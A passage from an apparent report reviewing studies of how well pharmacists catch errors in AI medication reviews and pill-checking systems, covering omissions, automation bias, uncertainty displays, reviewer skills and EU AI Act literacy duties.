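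A model may also apply a correct rule to the wrong patient. Normand and colleagues attributed only 14 per cent of failures to wrong facts and the rest to poor judgement of context. For example, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. Each recommendation follows a standard guideline, so to catch the error a reviewer would have to ask whether the guideline's aims still suited this woman.

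In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 AI models on pairs of questions that differed in a detail such as age, pregnancy or kidney function, so that a safety rule applied to one patient but not the other. Average accuracy was 63.6 per cent on ordinary questions and 45.1 per cent on the paired ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both questions correctly in only 48.3 per cent of pairs.

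Under the strict scoring, one wrong option made the whole answer wrong. Models had particular trouble withdrawing a warning that no longer applied. This error is more likely to deny a patient a suitable medicine than to poison them. The models' written reasons often mentioned the changed detail, but the final answer stayed the same. A reviewer who read only the reasoning could conclude that the model had taken the detail into account.

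Finally, performance can decline when local data change, even if the model does not. In Liu and colleagues' hospital sample, 29 per cent of prescriptions had a problem, and about 80 per cent of the system's alerts were right. They calculate that if only 5 per cent of prescriptions had a problem, about 35 per cent of alerts would be right, with the same model and sensitivity. Staff who learned to trust the alerts in the hospital would be wrong to trust them as much in a clinic where fewer prescriptions have problems.

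A change in drug codes could do similar damage by preventing the software from matching a medicine to its reference entry. Liu and colleagues' system sends unmatched drugs for manual review. Without this step, a system might keep producing normal-looking answers from less information.

### Why omissions are hardest to catch

Methotrexate, taken weekly for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis, usually needs folic acid alongside it to reduce side effects. In several of Normand and colleagues' cases, the patient had no folic acid and the model did not mention it. If the model's review listed four other genuine problems, a pharmacist could check each against the record, find it correct and approve the list without noticing that the folic acid was missing.

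To find an omission, the pharmacist has to work out independently what the list should contain, which means repeating most of the medication review. Checking four listed problems might take two minutes, but checking that there is no fifth can take as long as the original review, and the employer bought the software to save that time. The same applies to a prescription with no alert. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may give such prescriptions too little scrutiny, and they recommend auditing them regularly.

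Omissions are also common among serious errors, making up more than 80 per cent of the severe ones in Wu and colleagues' test. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models for harm from omissions and from wrong advice, and found higher average scores for omissions in all six. In manufacturing, the FDA's case against the US company Purolea involved a requirement that the company's AI tool had omitted.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the danger to an expert reader. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Normand and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study of AI-written consultation notes by Asgari and colleagues, in which fabrications were far more likely than omissions to be clinically significant.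 A false statement in a patient's notes can mislead everyone who reads them later, so which type of error is more harmful may depend on the task. Omissions are still harder to find, even if they are less harmful on average.

Other software might catch errors that human readers miss. Adding package-insert text to Liu and colleagues' model cut the number of prescriptions with a hallucination from 42 to 10 out of 213. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's answer could reduce harm, provided a strong model did the final review. They also found that mixing models from different companies worked better than using only one company's models. These results are a good reason not to spend an expert's time looking up brand names.

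Automated checking doesn't remove the need for an expert. Eight of the ten hallucinations that remained in Liu and colleagues' test concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs, so automated checking leaves the harder cases to the expert. A second model reading the same incomplete record also cannot recover a fact that nobody entered.

### Whether the expert improves the result

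Liu and colleagues compared pharmacists working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. Each prescription had one review with AI and one without. The model, Qwen3-14B, was small enough to run on the hospital's own server. More senior pharmacists had separately decided which prescriptions were inappropriate.

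| Who reviewed | Problem prescriptions missed (of 62) | False alarms (of 151) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 28 | 9 | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 0 | 15 | 93.0% |
| Pharmacist with AI | 1 | 5 | 97.2% |

The pharmacists and the AI were most accurate when they worked together, which also halved the average review time to just over a minute. But the pharmacists contributed only by dismissing alerts, correctly dismissing ten false alarms and wrongly dismissing one genuine warning. If missing a problem does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the AI would have done better alone.

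The test was also narrower than real practice. Most of the problems were medicines that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, and the sample contained no clinically significant interactions or confirmed contraindications. More experienced pharmacists would probably have missed fewer problems on their own.

An earlier comparison using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave a less clear result. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists 40 invented patient cases containing 91 errors. Pharmacists found 46 per cent of the errors alone and 61 per cent with the model, but the differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone caught 52 per cent and pharmacists using it caught 66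 per cent. But on dosing errors, the pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52 to 43 per cent with the model's help. This may be automation bias, which other experiments have measured directly.

Stronger evidence against relying on experts comes from *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025), which gave 27 Chinese hospital pharmacists a closed-book exam in prescription review. On questions with several correct answers, the best model got 80 per cent fully right and the pharmacists between 20 and 23 per cent. Senior pharmacists did no better than junior ones. On written answers, the best model scored 0.43 out of 1 and the pharmacists between 0.25 and 0.32, so neither did well. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap has probably grown since. But a closed-book exam on textbook cases rewards memory, and pharmacists can look things up at work.

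Wu and colleagues' randomised study is harder to dismiss. They gave 101 US physicians consultation cases with and without access to GPT-5.4. The model improved the physicians' treatment plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations the model had given them. If they had included all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's. The physicians were generalists answering specialist questions, so they were not quite the qualified experts that the argument assumes. But many pharmacists will also have to review output outside their specialty.

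In all four studies, people and models worked from the same written cases, so none measured how many errors a pharmacist would catch by asking the patient or phoning the surgery. Such extra information is the best remaining reason to expect an expert to improve on a strong model, but this reason applies only to reviews in which the expert can get it. A pharmacist who rechecks the same on-screen information from memory may make the result worse, and should dismiss a warning only for a specific reason.

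### Who can give reasons

Suppose a patient on the MASH tablet is harmed by an interaction with a second medicine, and the family asks why the pharmacy supplied both. The answer "the software passed it" gives them no reason to think the combination was safe. A pharmacist who had reviewed the case could say which risk they considered and why they accepted it, and the family or a regulator could then challenge that judgement.

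Any written explanation the software supplies is weak evidence of why it reached its result. Hou and colleagues' models often described the patient correctly and then gave an answer that did not reflect the description. Someone still has to check the output against the patient's record before relying on it.

One could object that a company can be accountable without anyone reviewing each output. The supplier could answer for the software's tested error rate, and the pharmacy's owner for the decision to use it. A patient seeking compensation may also be better off claiming against a solvent company than against a locum pharmacist. Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, even though models can't reliably flag uncertain outputs. They also doubt that people can sustain case-by-case review as the volume of AI recommendations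 grows.

This objection is largely right. The need for accountability justifies naming a responsible person or company, but it doesn't by itself justify having a human check every item. The amount of individual review needed for accountability should depend on the decision. For an accuracy check, a scanner's tested error rate may be reason enough to rely on the scanner. A clinical check depends on one patient's circumstances, and an average error rate can't explain why that patient received a particular medicine.

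## How well pharmacists catch AI errors

Pharmacists who check AI output can trust it too much or too little. Excessive trust, called automation bias, causes errors of commission and omission. A pharmacist commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by withholding the MASH tablet because the software wrongly flagged an interaction. A pharmacist commits an error of omission by missing a real problem because the software gave no warning. Pharmacists who have seen the software make mistakes may also develop unwarranted distrust and ignore it even though it is right more often than they are.

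Researchers measure these errors by giving people some wrong advice and comparing their decisions with those of people who had no advice. Few have done this with pharmacists. The most detailed experiments come from the University of Michigan and test whether pharmacists notice the wrong pills in a vial.

### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

In an early experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for them. The system warned about the dangerous drug for three patients. For another three it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For the remaining three it warned about a safe drug instead of the dangerous one.

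| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The students made both kinds of error, even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. But correct alerts helped a great deal, because the students missed about half of the dangerous drugs without alerts. If the students reacted the same way however reliable the system was, alerts would reduce missed errors overall as long as they caught more than about 41 per cent of the dangerous drugs.

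The 78 per cent figure may overstate the effect of a missing alert. The missing alert and the false alarm always occurred together, so a student who had dealt with the false alarm may have assumed that it was the only problem with that patient's list. The participants were also inexperienced, with an average age of 24, and few had any training in electronic prescribing. No real patient was at risk. The experiment is good evidence that automation bias occurs in prescribing, but weak evidence of how often an experienced pharmacist would show it.

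Interruptions and longer medication lists did not clearly affect automation bias. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that their simple and complex cases were too similar in difficulty.

Automation bias is also hard to reduce. Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts had little success, whether they let people experience the system's failures, taught them about the bias or prompted them to verify the advice. In other experiments, some people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Making the software more accurate reduces total errors, but people then rely on it more and are less likely to notice the errors that remain.

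People also differ widely in how readily they follow a machine. In *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking* (2023), eight drug dispensers in Tanzania each diagnosed ten written cases, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched to the AI's answer 25 per cent of the time, but one dispenser switched in seven of ten cases and another never did. Only 25 of the 80 original answers were correct, and the dispensers kept 55, so they kept at least 30 wrong ones. Keeping a wrong answer showed unwarranted distrust only when the AI's answer was better.

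### The Michigan pill-checking trial

The accuracy check is easier to study than prescribing because every vial has a right answer. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 web-based simulation with 30 licensed US pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled vials with reference images of the prescribed pills and accepted or rejected each vial. They each checked 100 vials without AI and 100 with it, and half the pharmacists started with the AI.

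The AI identified the pills from the photograph and compared their imprint, colour, shape and score line with the prescription. Four green boxes meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject". Half of the pharmacists saw only these boxes ("black-box" advice). The other half also saw a histogram of 50 estimates of the probability that the AI had identified the pill correctly. A single green bar meant the AI was confident, and a spread of colours meant it was not.

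The model is normally right 98.46 per cent of the time. Lester and colleagues chose images so that it was right only 79 per cent of the time, because otherwise the pharmacists would have seen too few errors. Of the 100 vials with AI advice, 76 contained the right pills. The AI approved 60 of these and wrongly rejected 16. The other 24 were misfills, or vials containing the wrong pills. The AI rejected 22 of these and wrongly approved two. Its advice was therefore right for 82 vials, but the 79 per cent figure excludes three misfills that it rejected after misidentifying the pills.

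The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The baseline was measured without AI advice, so each type of vial has the same baseline for right and wrong advice.

| Vial and AI advice | No AI | Black-box AI | AI with uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfill, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct fill, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
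| Correct fill, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All vials | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists working alone missed nearly one misfill in five. When the AI's advice was correct, pharmacists missed about one in 12 with a black-box AI and one in 26 with an AI that showed its uncertainty. Even though the AI they used was wrong far more often than the real model, both AI-assisted groups made more correct decisions overall than pharmacists working alone.

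The clearest harm came from false alarms. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill, pharmacists also rejected it in 19 per cent of cases with black-box advice and 14 per cent with uncertainty shown, compared with 5 per cent without AI. These errors of commission would usually have minor consequences in a pharmacy, because somebody would check the vial again. The simulation offered only "accept" and "reject", so some rejections may have meant "I'm not sure".

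### Whether showing uncertainty helps

Pharmacists caught 83.3 per cent of the misfilled vials that the AI wrongly advised them to approve when they saw the histogram, and 76.7 per cent without it. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against such advice. But each pharmacist saw only two of these vials, as Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) confirm in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, an analysis of the same experiment. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the percentages correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. If the two displays worked equally well, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four.

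The histogram also seems to have given no warning about these vials, since Kim and colleagues (2025) describe it as showing high certainty when the AI approved the wrong drug. Pharmacists' trust in the AI then fell further than in the group without the histogram, perhaps because the AI had been both confident and wrong. An uncertainty display can warn pharmacists of a mistake only if the model's confidence falls when it makes one, so this trial gives almost no support for the claimed protection.

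The evidence that the histogram helps is stronger for cases where the AI correctly rejects a misfill. Pharmacists who saw the histogram agreed with the AI in about 317 of 330 decisions, compared with about 303 of 330 for those who saw only the boxes. For 16 of these 22 vials, the histogram showed a wide spread, which may have made the pharmacists look more carefully. One participant said, "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down". Another found it easier to decide when the plot was all green, which helps with most vials but is dangerous when the AI is confidently wrong.

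Some of this difference may be due to the pharmacists themselves. Each person used only one display, so a few unusually careful or careless people could have affected the result. The histogram group was also younger, with an average age of 36 against 43.

Lester and colleagues suggest that seeing uncertainty made pharmacists more cautious and more likely to reject any vial. Pharmacists who saw the histogram did reject more of the correct fills that the AI approved, at 6 per cent against 1 per cent with black-box advice. But the explanation doesn't fit the false alarms, because these pharmacists accepted more of the correct fills that the AI rejected. The histogram was solid green for all the correct fills that the AI approved, so the extra rejections can't be a reaction to doubt about those particular vials.

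Pharmacists with the histogram decided faster, averaging 4.8 to 7.6 seconds depending on the type of vial and advice, compared with 5.1 to 9.3 seconds for the black-box group. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used webcams to track where the same pharmacists looked. Those with the histogram looked at the filled vial slightly longer, for a median of 0.92 seconds against 0.80. The two results are compatible because decision time includes more than looking at the vial, but the same research team drew different advice from them. Lester and colleagues prefer the display that shows uncertainty, while Tsai and colleagues favour the simpler black-box display because the histogram may overload users.

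The eye-tracking data provide some evidence that pharmacists did not simply copy the AI. Between 19 and 26 per cent of their fixations (moments of steady gaze) were on the AI's output, but they looked at the filled vial about as many times as without AI. When the advice was wrong, the median time they spent looking at the vial rose from 0.81 to 1.30 seconds. However, about 65 per cent of checks with the histogram ended with a look at the AI's output, compared with 32 per cent with the boxes alone. Eye-tracking also cannot show whether a pharmacist who looked at an imprint noticed that it was wrong.

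Showing a reviewer how uncertain the AI is may be less useful than showing them something they can check. In a study of chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, participants looked back and forth between the AI's output and the image more often when the AI was wrong, especially if its explanation could be compared with the image. The evidence that this led them to reject more wrong advice was weaker. A pill identification system could similarly display its reading of the imprint. A pharmacist can quickly compare that with the tablet, but has no similar way to check a probability of 70 per cent.

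Kim and colleagues also found that pharmacists who saw the histogram trusted the AI more by the end of the experiment than those who did not, although their average trust over the whole session was not significantly higher. More trust is an improvement only if it leads to better decisions, and the histogram group made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. Both groups lost more trust after an error than they gained after correct advice, which could lead to unwarranted distrust of a system that is usually right.

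### Advice before or after the pharmacist decides

Another way to reduce automation bias is to withhold the AI's advice until the pharmacist has made a decision, so that they have to examine the vial themselves. However, people may then defend their first answer, and the AI cannot save the pharmacist time on that first check.

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, tested both arrangements with 50 US pharmacists in 2024. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials with the AI's advice on screen from the start, 100 with a message that appeared only if the AI disagreed with their decision, and 100 without AI. As in the first trial, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy to about 79 per cent.

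The paper reports how the timing of the AI's advice affected trust, but not how it affected errors. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill, trust fell by 17.8 points out of 100 if the advice came afterwards and by 16.0 points if it was there from the start. This small difference doesn't show which arrangement is safer, although the trial was designed to answer that question. A copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2024) lists decision accuracy and reaction time among the main outcomes. It also shows that results were posted to the registry in November 2025, but no paper on accuracy appears to have followed.

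The trust paper gives some information about errors because it counts how often the AI disagreed with a pharmacist's first decision. Two rows of these counts appear to be swapped. The paper lists about 800 cases in which the AI approved a misfill and far fewer in which it rejected a correct fill, although each pharmacist saw at most five vials of the first kind and 16 of the second. With those counts swapped back, the pharmacists' first decisions, before they saw any advice, were as follows.

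| Vial | AI's assessment | First decisions | Pharmacist correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill | Right | 1,045 | 90.9% |
| Misfill | Wrong | 90 | 75.6% |
| Correct fill | Right | 2,841 | 96.5% |
| Correct fill | Wrong | 798 | 96.4% |

Pharmacists missed 24 per cent of the misfills that the AI also missed, compared with 9 per cent of those it recognised. This is probably because both confuse pills that look alike. In 93 per cent of its wrong identifications, the AI confused medicines of the same colour and shape. A pharmacist's check therefore removes fewer of the AI's errors than the pharmacist's overall accuracy would suggest.

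These counts also help to interpret the first trial, which used different images for the checks with and without AI. The vials that the AI got wrong might simply have been harder to check, and for misfills this seems to be the case. In the second trial, pharmacists caught 76 per cent of the misfills that the AI missed before they had seen any advice. In the first, they caught 77 or 83 per cent after seeing wrong advice. Wrong advice to approve therefore had little visible effect, although the numbers are small.

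The AI's false alarms are different because they probably changed pharmacists' decisions. In the second trial, pharmacists accepted 96 per cent of the correct fills that the AI would wrongly reject, so these vials were not unusually hard to judge. In the first trial, with the wrong advice on screen, pharmacists accepted only 81 or 86 per cent. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different pharmacists and sets of images, but it suggests that the Michigan pharmacists' automation bias led mainly to unnecessary rejections.

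Showing advice after the pharmacist has decided also causes false alarms. The AI interrupted pharmacists 1,031 times, and the pharmacist had been right in 837 of these cases, largely because the AI's accuracy was artificially low. If the AI worked at its true accuracy and misfills were as rare as they are in practice, roughly 70 per cent of interruptions would be correct. Almost all of the correct interruptions would concern vials that the pharmacist had wrongly rejected.

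Evidence from other professions is mixed on when to give the advice. Kim and colleagues cite one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they received the advice after making their own decision, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they received it first. The radiologists rarely changed their minds once they had decided, so timing may matter less than whether people are willing to reconsider.

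### How pharmacists would share the work

Before the trials, the Michigan team asked pharmacists how they would want to use such a system. Zheng, Rowell and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, held three rounds of focus groups with eight pharmacists and discussed three arrangements:

- The pharmacist checks every vial, and the AI raises an alert if it disagrees. The pharmacists expected this to be more accurate but to save no time.
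- The AI checks first, and the pharmacist gives final approval. They expected it to be faster but worried that they would check less carefully after the AI had approved a vial.
- The AI approves vials by itself and refers only uncertain ones to a pharmacist. This would free the most time, but they were uneasy about high-risk medicines and about not seeing every prescription.

The pharmacists generally preferred a system in which the AI handles low-risk medicines when its confidence is high and a pharmacist reviews the rest. This is sensible in principle, but somebody has to decide which medicines are low-risk and how much confidence is enough. The pharmacists could not agree on an acceptable error rate. The AI's confidence is also a doubtful basis for deciding what to review if it can be high when the answer is wrong, as it was in the trial.

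Several of the pharmacists' practical requests would address weaknesses in the experiments. They wanted an "unsure" option and a picture of the pill that the AI was most likely to confuse with the right one. They also wanted to handle the medicine, because a photograph taken from above may not show a different pill lower in the vial. Some worried that the AI's database might not include products imported during shortages.

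The pharmacists were aware of both automation bias and distrust. They worried about complacency and proposed testing the system with intentional errors, which employers can also use to test reviewers. But one pharmacist said they would lose much of their trust in the system and switch it off if a single wrong medicine went out. That would be unreasonable if the AI made fewer such errors than the pharmacists using it.

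### An example with 10,000 vials

The trial percentages are easier to judge as numbers of vials. Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 vials and 1.5 per cent, or 150, contain the wrong pills. If the AI's true accuracy of 98.46 per cent applies equally to misfills and correct fills, it would wrongly approve about two misfills and wrongly reject about 152 correct vials. The table combines these figures with the pharmacists' decisions in Lester and colleagues' trial.

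| Who decides | Misfills that pass | Correct vials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist without AI | 28 | 530 |
| Pharmacist with black-box AI | 13 | 106 |
| Pharmacist with uncertainty shown | 6 | 590 |
| AI alone | 2 | 152 |

For example, black-box AI correctly rejects 147.7 of the 150 misfills, but pharmacists overrule it in 8.2 per cent of those cases, so 12.1 misfills pass. The AI wrongly approves the other 2.3, and pharmacists miss 23.3 per cent of those, or about 0.5. In total, just under 13 misfills pass.

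Pharmacists catch six or seven more misfills when the AI shows its uncertainty than when it gives black-box advice, but they also make nearly 490 more unnecessary rejections, or about 75 for each extra misfill caught. If rechecking each rejection takes 30 seconds, stopping one patient from receiving the wrong medicine takes a little under 40 minutes. That would be worth doing for methotrexate or a blood thinner, but harder to justify for a vitamin tablet.

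More misfills pass when a pharmacist has the final say than when the AI decides alone, because pharmacists sometimes accept vials that the AI has rightly rejected. A better rule would be to release a vial only if both the pharmacist and the AI approve it, and to have someone re-examine all the others. The pharmacist would still catch most of the AI's mistaken approvals, and at the trial's rates about one misfill per 20,000 vials would pass both checks. The rule would also lead to about 230 unnecessary re-examinations per 10,000 vials with black-box advice, or about 720 if the AI showed its uncertainty.

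These numbers all depend on the assumed share of misfills. Lester and colleagues cite a 1.5 per cent rate of dispensing errors despite pharmacists' checks, so the rate before checking could be higher. Tsai and colleagues cite a newer estimate of 2.4 errors per 100 prescriptions in community pharmacies. Both figures include errors other than the wrong pills, such as labelling mistakes. If the true share of misfills were 3 per cent, twice as many misfills would pass in every row.

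The baseline without AI is uncertain too. In the second Michigan trial, the pharmacists' first decisions were more accurate, and at those rates they would pass about 14 misfills and reject about 340 correct vials. Against that baseline, black-box AI would have almost no advantage in catching misfills but would still prevent many unnecessary rejections. Those pharmacists knew they would be challenged if the AI's result differed from theirs, so their first decisions may not represent normal work without AI.

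### Why a real pharmacy may differ

In the first trial, 24 per cent of the vials were misfills, compared with 1.5 per cent in the example. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Someone who finds a wrong vial every few minutes keeps expecting another, but after 60 or 70 correct vials in a row, accepting becomes a habit. Pharmacists at work would therefore probably miss a larger share of misfills than in the trial, and reject fewer correct vials.

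AI errors would also be much rarer than in the trial, where the AI gave wrong advice on 18 of every 100 vials. At its true accuracy, it would be wrong on about one vial in 65. Most of these errors would be false alarms, and the AI would approve a misfill only about once in 4,300 vials. Lester and colleagues report that an average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, so its staff would see a wrongly approved vial about once every three and a half weeks. By then they would have seen thousands of correct approvals, which would give them good reason to trust the AI's next approval.

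The pharmacists in the simulation also learned after each AI-assisted check whether they had been right, which could teach them when to doubt the AI. In a pharmacy, a pharmacist learns of a missed misfill only if a patient or colleague notices it. The experiment took about an hour and had none of the phone calls and queues of a normal shift, and the participants knew that researchers were recording their decisions.

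Most of these differences would make pharmacists less accurate both with and without AI, so the trial is a better guide to whether AI helps than to how many errors would remain. Reliance on the AI is an exception, because it could grow over months of accurate advice. Pharmacists might also lose skill at checking pills themselves. A one-hour experiment can't measure either change.

The AI's accuracy may not transfer to other settings either. The researchers trained and tested it on photographs taken by a robot at one mail-order pharmacy, and left out blurred images when choosing vials for the trials. A different camera or a new manufacturer's tablets could reduce its accuracy.

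### Errors in the clinical check

Some evidence shows how much pharmacists miss unaided in the clinical check, but very little shows how well they catch an AI's errors. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026), an experienced pharmacist caught 45.9 per cent of prescription errors and raised no false alarms. A hospital's rule-based software caught 67.6 per cent but produced many unnecessary alerts. The pharmacist's result is close to Ong and colleagues' finding, and the junior pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' hospital study did only somewhat better on their own.

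With baselines this low, even a fairly unreliable AI could help pharmacists catch more errors, but it could also draw their attention away from the errors it misses. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the time saved in their study to the system flagging suspicious prescriptions, which let pharmacists concentrate on those. This is safe only if few of the other prescriptions contain a problem. Because the AI missed nothing in their sample, the study could not test whether a pharmacist would notice an error without an alert.

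The drop in accuracy on dosing errors in Ong and colleagues' experiment is a warning sign, but none of these studies measured how often a qualified pharmacist stops a dangerous prescription after an AI has passed it. The closest figure comes from Lyell and colleagues' study of medical students, who caught 22 per cent of the dangerous drugs when the system warned them about a safe one instead.

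## The skills a reviewer needs

To stop a dangerous prescription that an AI system has passed, a pharmacist must know the subject well enough to reach the right answer unaided, know how the tool tends to fail, be able to check its output in the time available, and be willing to refuse or escalate when others want the prescription approved. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A kidney specialist may not know that a model doesn't account for body weight, while the junior pharmacist who discovered this may not feel able to delay a consultant's prescription.

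### A missed dose reduction

In an invented example, an 84-year-old woman who weighs 62 kg takes 300 mg of gabapentin three times a day for nerve pain. Her blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is 130 micromoles per litre. An AI medication review correctly flags a duplicated laxative and an overdue blood pressure check. It also reports that the gabapentin dose suits her kidney function, citing the licensed dosing table.

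The body clears gabapentin through the kidneys, so the maximum dose depends on how well they work. In the UK it is 900 mg a day for a creatinine clearance of 30 to 49 ml per minute, and 600 mg for 15 to 29. Pharmacists usually estimate clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a woman is:

(140 − age) × weight in kg × 1.04 ÷ creatinine in micromoles per litre

For this patient the result is 56 × 62 × 1.04 ÷ 130, or about 28 ml per minute. Her dose is therefore 50% above the maximum, which could make her drowsy and cause a fall. The AI instead used the eGFR that laboratories report automatically, which doesn't take weight into account. Hers is about 33, so the tool applied the wrong row of the table, although it cited the right table.

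To catch this unaided, a pharmacist needs to know that the kidneys clear gabapentin, that the two estimates can differ in older people, and which one the table uses. Without that knowledge, they would see a kidney result of 33, find the row for 30 to 49 and approve the dose. They don't need to remember the formula, because a calculator can supply it.

The pharmacist needs equally specific knowledge of the tool, namely that it takes the eGFR from the record and never calculates creatinine clearance. A general warning that AI can fabricate information would lead the pharmacist to look for invented content, which this review does not contain. Most failures in Normand and colleagues' study of GP records were likewise errors of judgement rather than fact.

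An efficient check starts before the pharmacist opens the AI's review. They look through the medicines list for drugs cleared by the kidneys, calculate the clearance once and decide roughly what each dose should be. Checking only the AI's citation would falsely reassure them, because the table does allow 900 mg for a value of 33. The review also omits the patient's weight, so the AI cannot have used the formula, but only someone who knows what the formula requires would notice.

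The pharmacist then has to act, even if there is a queue at the counter or the surgery replies that the software has already checked the dose. Simply refusing the supply could also cause harm, since stopping gabapentin suddenly can bring on withdrawal symptoms. The pharmacist needs to reach the prescriber that day, give both kidney results, propose a lower dose and record the answer. They should be ready to change their mind if, for example, the surgery has a newer blood test.

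### Evidence on expertise and checking

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI advice, although the clearest figures come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and just over 45 per cent.

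Even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The product was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists would go wrong at work. Experience may have made people more confident about disagreeing, as well as more knowledgeable. Years in the job are not a reliable measure of knowledge. In Yang and colleagues' prescription exam, senior pharmacists did no better than junior ones.

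How much science a reviewer needs is disputed. *In defence of the drug, two hearts, one profession* argues that a pharmacist without training in the molecular sciences cannot critically evaluate a model's output. That is too strong for the gabapentin case, where the reviewer needs to know how the body clears the drug but not its chemical structure. The argument is more convincing for an assessor who must judge a prediction that an impurity will damage DNA.

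Tracing a claim to its source can mislead a reviewer, although it is standard advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians' answers rose from 70.8 per cent without an LLM to 82.6 per cent with one. The physicians also rated whether the sources the LLM cited supported its answer.

| When the physician and the LLM disagreed | No source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
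|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: physician adopted its answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: physician resisted its answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians who found a supporting source were much more willing to follow the LLM, whether it was right or wrong. The comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused this, since a wrong answer with an apparently supportive source may be more plausible anyway. But the finding fits the gabapentin example, where the source is genuine and the error is in applying it to this patient. A reviewer who opens a source should therefore check whether it contains the claim and whether the patient meets its conditions.

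The software's explanations are not a dependable substitute for the reviewer's own skills. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The evidence gives little reason to require reviewers to complete a full unaided review before reading the AI's answer every time. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Evidence on timing from other professions is mixed. A short independent check of the riskiest point, such as kidney function in an 84-year-old, takes less effort and is harder for the AI's answer to influence.

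### What the EU's AI Act requires

From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but this "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level".

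According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. Small independent pharmacies would presumably be among those relieved of this burden. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

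Article 4 applies to all AI systems, including those outside the high-risk class. A company whose staff use an LLM to write case narratives has to support their AI literacy, even though Article 26's stricter rules on competence and training do not apply. Employers must also take account of what staff already know and of the people on whom they will use the system. Article 4 doesn't require anyone to know the medicine, check an output in a particular way or practise rejecting one.

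It also does not require a test. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, employers need no certificate, standard course or advance inspection. The regulator still recommends keeping good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm. These records can show who attended a course, but not whether they would notice a dose taken from the wrong row of a dosing table.

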